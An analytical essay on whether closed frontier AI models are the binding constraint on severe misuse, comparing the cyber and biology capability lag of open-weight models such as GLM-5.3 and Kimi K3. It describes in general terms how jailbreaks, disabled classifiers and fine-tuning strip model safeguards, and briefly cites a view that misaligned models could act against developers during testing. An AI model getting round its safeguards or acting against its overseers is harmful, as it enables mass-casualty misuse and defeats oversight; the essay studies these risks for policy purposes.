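# Closed frontier AI models as the binding case for severe misuse

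## The argument and its premises

Developers release large AI models in two main ways. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and others use it through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour), run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. Some arrangements fall between closed and open-weight, such as access for approved users only. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for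 Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the public release of weights as the important dividing line, because until then a developer can still update filters, cut off users or shut the model down.

The argument concerns severe misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to work towards mass casualties or major damage to critical systems. Discussion centres on biological weapons and offensive hacking. In both fields the main concern is uplift, meaning what a model adds to a person's existing ability to do harm. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described uplift as help towards serious harm that malicious actors could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine.

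Developers try to withhold that help with safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Finally, they monitor use and control who gets access. A jailbreak is any technique for getting past these measures. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets the model to answer most harmful requests in a domain.

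Developers of closed frontier models (the most capable models in existence at a given date) devote substantial resources to making them hard to jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5 came out to double the number of researchers and engineers working on this, and it set the classifiers so cautiously that they block many harmless requests. Yet an attacker who runs into those safeguards can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Why, then, put so much effort into protecting closed models?

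The usual answer is that the unprotected models are not yet good enough for the worst attacks. If the most dangerous help appears first in closed frontier models, their safeguards limit severe misuse for as long as open models lag, however poorly protected the open models are. Closed models are then the binding case, meaning that improving safeguards anywhere else leaves the overall risk about the same. This answer is plausible, but it combines several claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

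### Why open weights cannot keep their safeguards

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all need control over access to the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. On a closed service, a classifier sits between the user and the model, on the developer's machines, where the user cannot change or remove it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier too, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external tools trivial to disable. Monitoring and bans also fail on open-weight models, because the developer never sees the requests and has no account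 to close.

That leaves the safeguards a developer can train into the weights. The main example is refusal training, which AISI describes as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. People reverse it by fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts the parameters and is commonly used for innocent purposes. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so onerous. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods so far for making a model forget a dangerous ability and resist relearning it withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

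Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, because it leaves the model with less dangerous ability to unlock. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering sharply reduced what a model knew about biological risks, though another team's filtering, applied to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, proved ineffective. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge. It also protects only the models whose developers choose to do it, and an attacker can use a different one.

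Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* disputed the reasoning, but the company disabled both models for every customer. It restored access at the start of July, after training a new classifier against the reported technique. No one could have withdrawn or repaired an open-weight model in this way, because existing copies would have kept working.

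The claim that "anyone can download it" needs some qualification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open models requires substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This barrier is real but limited, since one competent person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with many others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and focuses its concern on highly motivated malicious actors.

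### The five premises

The case for treating closed models as the binding case runs as follows.

1. Severe harm of a given kind needs a model whose ability is above some level.
2. Closed models reach that level before open-weight models do.
3. The safeguards on closed models can hold well enough to keep that ability from most attackers.
4. The ability does not leak quickly into models without safeguards.
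5. The time gained is useful.

The idea of a level comes from the developers' own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds as a shared component of company policies. A threshold is the point at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. Fable 5's design relies on the same idea. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback makes sense only if most of the danger comes from abilities the weaker model lacks.

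A single threshold of model ability is a simplification. A state weapons programme with trained scientists needs different help from a lone novice, so the threshold varies with the kind of attack and attacker. If harm instead rises smoothly with ability, with no threshold, the argument supports only the narrower claim that closed models add some risk beyond what open models already pose.

In cyber offence, closed models have fairly clearly been the first to reach new levels of capability. The most capable models in AISI's cyber evaluations have consistently been closed since 2023. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had observed, were closed too. That order may not hold for every skill. Zhang notes that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 led the field in searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026. An open model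 could in principle be the first to reach a dangerous ability too.

In the premise about safeguards, "well enough" means much less than perfectly. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find universal ones. Its stated aim is to keep jailbreaks either narrow, so that they unlock little, or very hard to produce, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. Monitors have many chances to catch an attacker who needs the model for days of continuous work, but very few to catch one who needs only a few good answers, so the same safeguards might hold well enough against the first kind of attack but not the second.

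A closed model's abilities can leak if someone steals the weights or if a rival trains its own model on the closed model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distil Claude and warns that they could spread near-frontier abilities to models without appropriate safeguards. Developers also give vetted organisations a less restricted model through trusted access programmes, and each programme increases the number of users who have to be trustworthy. Even without a leak, other developers will probably reach the same ability in time as they improve their own models.

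The last premise matters because strong safeguards on closed models only delay the harm unless defenders use the time to make repairs. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the gap this way with Project Glasswing, which gave selected cyber defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

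Three of the five premises determine whether closed models are the binding case, and for how long. They concern whether a dangerous level of capability exists, who reaches it first, and how fast the ability spreads. Whether work on the models' safeguards is worthwhile also depends on the other two premises, that the safeguards hold and that someone uses the time before the ability spreads. Closed models could be the binding case and still be badly protected, which would be the worst combination.

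### The condition for being the binding case

The word "binding" comes from the mathematics of optimisation. Suppose a bakery has enough flour for 500 loaves a day but an oven that can bake only 200. The oven is the binding constraint because a bigger one would raise output, while more flour alone would not.

An attacker's position differs in one respect. The bakery needs both flour and oven, so the smaller capacity decides. The attacker needs only one good model, so the better of the available sources decides. For a given kind of attack, let T be the level of ability that severe harm requires. Let O be the ability of the best unprotected model and C the full ability of the best closed one. Finally, let S be the ability an attacker can actually get out of closed models in spite of their safeguards, which lies somewhere between nothing and C. The attacker then has the larger of O and S to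 work with, and closed models are the binding case when

O < T ≤ C.

While this holds, severe misuse depends on S. Safeguards prevent the harm as long as they keep S below T, but a jailbreak that raises S above T makes it possible. Adding protection to today's open models would change little, since they are below T anyway. Once O reaches T, an attacker can get enough ability from open models, so stronger safeguards on closed models no longer prevent that kind of harm. If even C is below T, neither kind of model is capable enough for the attack, and safeguards are a precaution for the future.

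To estimate O, a tester has to find out what an open-weight model can do once someone has modified it for harm. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that the company's policy treats as high risk in biology. If T is set at that level, gpt-oss was below it. The comparison doesn't determine C, because a closed model stronger than o3 could already have been above that level. The models are old now, but fine-tuning is still the right way to estimate O, because an attacker can do it too.

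C needs the opposite treatment. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with American closed models, it switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximal ability. Refusals from the public versions would have lowered their scores and made the open model look closer to the frontier than it was. The "unprotected" class also includes more than open-weight models. A stolen copy of a closed model counts as unprotected. For hacking, so does a closed model on general sale that has no classifiers to block hacking requests.

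All these quantities differ between fields, and the verdict may too. In cyber offence, the condition no longer holds at one important level. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported similarly strong abilities in Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison. Tests by the security firm Irregular had more mixed results. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers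 say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models. O has therefore probably passed T if T is the ability to build an exploit, but may still be below it if T is the ability to carry out a long attack reliably.

These findings don't settle the matter in biology, and AISI warns against using its cyber results to infer other abilities. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related requests was enough. Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill with uses in gene therapy and in the design of dangerous viruses. Anthropic therefore routed most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, which suggests the company thinks C is at or near T for some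 biological harms. If open models remain below T for those harms, closed models are the binding case in biology, though they no longer are for building exploits.

The condition also holds only for a limited time, from when a closed model crosses T until an unprotected model does. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it, which AISI put at four to seven months for cyber in mid-2026. Meanwhile, a stronger closed model may cross a higher level and start a new period there, so the argument can stop being true of one kind of attack while becoming true of a worse one. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks uses a similar comparison, giving a low score for capability gain to any jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker, widely available models can already do.

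Some critics hold that open models are already the binding case. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a LessWrong essay, stresses that bad actors have access to open models by default and that no one can monitor how they use them on their own hardware. Others think that the theft of weights, or misaligned models acting against their developers' intentions, matters more than misuse through a company's service. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a smart misaligned model would do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer had access to it.

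## Why new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in closed models

Closed models have led in cyber offence since at least 2023, but a few years of results could reflect chance differences in what developers were working on. The premise that closed models reach dangerous levels first is stronger if their lead has a lasting cause. The usual explanation is that the most capable models cost the most to train, and developers who have spent that much rarely give the model away.

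### How falling costs keep the largest investors ahead

Training a model takes a huge amount of compute, meaning calculations on specialised chips. The cost of training a model to any given level of performance falls fast. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the saving came from chips, whose calculations per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms improved faster, halving the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

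The paper combines these trends in a simple mathematical model. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) calculations (h for hardware), and an AI model trained with them reaches a performance of p = f_a(f_h(i)) (a for algorithms). Improvements in both functions have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the richest developers as well. The developer that spends the most is therefore the first to reach a new ability when efficiency gains make it possible.

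An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Three developers spend $640 million, $80 million and $10 million on each training run, and these budgets never change. At the start, $1 million buys one point of performance, and the number of points it buys doubles every six months. A dangerous ability, X, requires 1,280 points.

| Month | Points per $1 million | Largest investor ($640m) | Second developer ($80m) | Small developer ($10m) |
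|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 640 | 80 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | **1,280 (reaches X)** | 160 | 20 |
| 24 | 16 | 10,240 | **1,280 (reaches X)** | 160 |
| 42 | 128 | 81,920 | 10,240 | **1,280 (reaches X)** |

The largest investor reaches X in month 6 and is the only developer with it for 18 months, because the second developer spends one-eighth as much and needs three more doublings to reach it. By then, the largest investor has eight times as many points as the second, which may be enough for something worse than X.

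Leading AI developers have raised their training budgets and now share less of what they learn, and both changes lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture and data but almost none for GPT-4.

Pilz and colleagues offer a conceptual model and don't measure the curves. The model's prediction about who comes first is fairly robust, since it assumes only that everyone faces roughly the same costs and that more spending keeps helping. Its prediction about the length of the lag is much less certain. If the historical rates above applied to language models, efficiency would double about every six and a half months, and a developer outspent eightfold would be about 20 months behind. AISI estimated a lag of only four to seven months for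 cyber. The spending gap that matters may be smaller than eightfold, efficiency may now improve faster than it did, or followers may get much of their ability through means other than their own spending, such as published research and distillation.

The lead can also disappear where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little. Followers can then catch up, though usually after the leader has reached the ceiling. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability may also not know its model has it. Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, a developer may miss such an ability until the model is in wide use.

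### Why the largest investors stay closed

This mechanism does not require the largest investor to keep its model closed. If that investor published the weights on the day it finished training, open models would have no lag. Pilz and colleagues point out that Meta, a large compute investor, published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, which let others skip the cost of training.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their models closed. Closed models let American companies earn money from subscriptions, business licences and usage fees, as DW describes. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can sell access to the same model without having paid to train it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A developer with $640 million to recover has more to lose from releasing its weights than one with $10 million to recover.

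This tendency has exceptions. DW also reports a view that open release benefits Chinese labs in another way, because developers around the world help improve and test their models. It is unclear whether that benefit can fund training at the frontier. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea calls Z.ai's commercial footing "completely unsustainable", though he blames the rising cost of running AI agents and doesn't mention the free weights.

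The leading labs also hold stronger models than they release to the public. Mythos Preview went to selected defenders, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Some US labs have slowed releases over security risks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Comparing public release dates therefore understates how early an ability appeared, because it existed in a closed model for some time before the public could use it. An attacker can't jailbreak a model he can't query, so an unreleased model poses a misuse risk mainly through theft or an insider.

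### Chips as a cause of the lag

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on how much compute Chinese developers can get. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, with a range of roughly a tenth to a quarter. Most of that compute comes from domestic companies and from renting chips in the cloud.

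The shortage has been visible to customers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 when demand for Kimi K3 strained its capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports in November that DeepSeek was cutting off long conversations for non-paying users and capping their daily use. Chips that are serving customers can't train the next model at the same time.

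China's domestic chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that a large Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The software tools for Chinese chips are also poorly documented and prone to bugs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which expects Chinese developers to keep training with Western chips whenever they can get them. They could still train on domestic chips at a higher cost.

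A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented compute. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Linked data centres are counted together towards the threshold for significant compute. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

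Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose that each of its models comes out five months behind the closed frontier. The frontier keeps moving until the next release, so just before that release the model is 11 months behind on a six-month cycle and 17 months behind on a twelve-month one. The effect on open models as a group would be smaller, because other developers release at other times. But Moonshot isn't alone. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, and the same report says that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. (Better defences against distillation had already held it up.)

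These are forecasts by people close to the companies, made within days of the rule taking effect, and they depend on the rule working. Earlier controls did not stop all access to restricted chips. The US government says that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report about a deal for 32 servers with banned chips, though Moonshot disputes the documents. The company has strong reasons to keep trying, because it plans to make Kimi K4 much larger than K3, and it has been looking for more Blackwell chips (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

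Chip scarcity also pushes developers to make their models more efficient. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, chip controls are slowing progress that depends on more computing power while encouraging gains in efficiency, and any of those gains that Z.ai publishes will help other developers too. The rule also doesn't stop a well-funded developer outside China from publishing its weights.

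### GLM-5.3 and gains from post-training

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, producing a base model. In post-training, the developer shapes the base model by training it on examples and rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Pre-training has traditionally been the expensive stage, and it is the one people mean when they say only a few companies can afford a frontier model.

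Z.ai's description of its model, *GLM-5.3*, gives some reason to doubt that account. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. The company scaled up its existing recipe, using a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces in which the model attempted long tasks. Its staff couldn't build enough of these, so AI agents built some, and a separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploiting flaws.

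Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the surprise was only partial. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not set out to improve exploit-building nearly as much, and that skill grew because the model was pursuing rewards for exploiting flaws.

This jump weakens the premise mainly by making open models' progress harder to predict. A government or a rival that watched for giant pre-training runs would have had no warning of it, and Z.ai itself misjudged it. An open developer could cross a dangerous threshold between one base model and the next without meaning to. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public under a permissive licence, another group with the right skills and enough compute could also cross one by doing its own post-training, without paying for the base model. The best unprotected model can therefore become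 more capable even when no developer releases anything.

So far, new dangerous capabilities have still tended to appear first in closed models. GLM-5.3 was not cheap in total, because it builds on a large earlier investment. According to Business Wire, the GLM-5 family began with a 744-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Closed developers can also scale up post-training, with more compute and often from stronger base models, so the performance effect applies at this stage too. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models at building exploits in Z.ai's own tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places it six to seven months behind them on overall cyber ability. It scored slightly higher than they did on a test of finding known flaws, where the leading models' scores were close together. The ceiling argument predicts this result, although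 the ceiling may be a limit of the test rather than of the skill.

### Specialised biological models

The economic argument covers only abilities that are expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for highly specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They suggest that similar design tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

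At that scale a university group can often afford the training, and academic groups commonly publish their code and weights. Both parts of the explanation then fail, because the cost of training doesn't keep followers out and there is little business to protect. If a specialised tool alone can take an attacker past the dangerous threshold, closed general-purpose models are not the binding case for that attacker.

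How often that happens depends on what the attacker lacks. A trained team might need only a specialised tool, which answers a narrow kind of question for someone who knows what to ask and what to do with the answer. A less skilled attacker would need help with much else, including how to choose and run the tools, and a general-purpose model is more useful for that. Closed models could still be the binding case for such an attacker, even though the attacker also uses open tools.

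The exception may also be shrinking. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at one virus-related prediction task. This is a single result, but it suggests that large general-purpose models can outperform specialised tools at the tasks those tools were built for. If that becomes common, the most dangerous capabilities in biology will again require models that are expensive to train.

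## How far open models trail on cyber offence

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones in cyber offence, usually in months. To convert test scores into months, they give the same tasks to an open model and a series of closed ones, find an earlier closed model that scored about the same, and subtract the release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If it performs like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, it is a little over four months behind.

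### Choices that change the answer

The estimated lag can change by months depending on the rule for matching open models to closed ones. Epoch AI's general index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, which is between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). K2.6 was about eight and a half months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if it is counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier moved past K2.6's level.

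Epoch AI counts in the second way, and its test for catching up is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, the best open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Requiring a higher score outright would have raised the average to six months.

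The measured lag also depends on the date of comparison, because the lag grows between open releases. AISI compares release dates, so it measures each open model when its lag is smallest. Epoch averages the lag over every day in the period, which should give somewhat longer lags for the same models.

### GLM-5.2 in mid-2026

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of the cyber capabilities of open and closed models, using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each measuring a specific skill such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking web applications or working out how a program functions without its source code. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

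The other was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack on its own. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed.

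| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| 32-step network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | nearly 7 months |
| 32-step network | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | about 7 months or more |

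AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the comparison. Its earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found a gap of six to ten months. In the simulated network test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on.

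The faster the frontier is moving, the larger the difference in ability that a lag of this size represents. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 70% as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind about 55% as long. The real difference in mid-2026 was probably larger, because AISI gives eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time and the report's data end in 2025, before the jumps in closed models' abilities in April 2026.

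In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI also judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that testers can compare models that took different sets of tasks. On its scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks of some kind would then solve about ten in eleven.

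In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of one set of hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5, released less than two months earlier, solved 71%. SaferAI, a nonprofit, placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These findings can both be right, because when the best models have just improved sharply, a model a few months behind them may solve only about half as many tasks.

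The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. Running the weights on one's own machines would cost a different amount. An attacker with a fixed budget can afford more attempts with an open model, which partly makes up for its lower success rate.

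### Kimi K3 and the hardest steps

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built around a real vulnerability in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given the vulnerability's location and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scores progress with 16 markers, which range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. A model's score is the percentage of markers it reaches across all the tasks.

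Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier assessment had given GLM-5.2 21%, so differences of a few points mean little. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on 20 on average. The overall score understates this gap because it includes intermediate markers, which are of little use to an attacker who wants to take over a computer.

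The network test gave a less absolute result. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

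Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time will finish about one run in ten, while a model that succeeds 99% of the time will finish about seven in ten. An open model could therefore come close to the frontier on individual skills and still fail at most complete attacks. A modest further gain in reliability would then turn it from a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does, with little warning from tests of individual skills.

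UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a small selection of tests. They also say the network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the end. They conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has initial access, which is a real danger but a much smaller one than being able to break into well-defended systems.

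### GLM-5.3 at finding and exploiting flaws

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. Z.ai's own test results, as listed by eWeek, show that a model's lag can vary widely between related skills. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests vulnerability detection, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. But it trailed Mythos 5 on two tests of exploitation, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench and completing 130 tasks against 247 on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit.

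Mythos 5 was available by mid-June, so the lag at finding flaws was at most two months. GLM-5.3 trails by much more on ExploitBench, but a large difference in score does not necessarily mean a long lag. The table shows Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 alongside government testers' figures for the other models.

| Model | Type | Announced | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 41% |
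| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | June 2026 | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | June 2026 | 21–24% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 | 54% |

GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5, but well ahead of GPT-5.5 and nearly level with Mythos Preview. The latter two models were about four months old, and closed models had improved a great deal between April and June. The comparison is rough because Z.ai may have run the benchmark differently from the government testers.

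Two outside evaluations make Z.ai's figures more believable. Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ by about the same factor.

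AISI warned in July that the narrowing gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 nearly repeated the larger of those jumps on ExploitBench.

The binding case depends on the lag at T, the level of ability that an attack requires. If T is the ability to build sophisticated exploits without human help, the lag was four to five months, from Mythos Preview in April to GLM-5.3 in August. Ament, Edelman and colleagues have since used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for Firefox (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

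If T is the ability to reliably complete long attacks on whole networks, open models still lagged in October, when GLM-5.3 managed only 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Irregular's scenarios differ from The Last Ones, so the two sets of results don't give a lag in months. The results do suggest that open models reached the exploit-building threshold well before this one.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

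*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This looks longer than the four-to-five-month lag at exploit-building, but much of the difference may come from the date the lag is counted from. Epoch's newsletter describes the result as a comparison between today's best open model and the best closed models from six to seven months ago (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Counting back from mid-October gives March or April. GLM-5.3 had come out two months before mid-October, so its lag when Z.ai announced it would have been four to five months.

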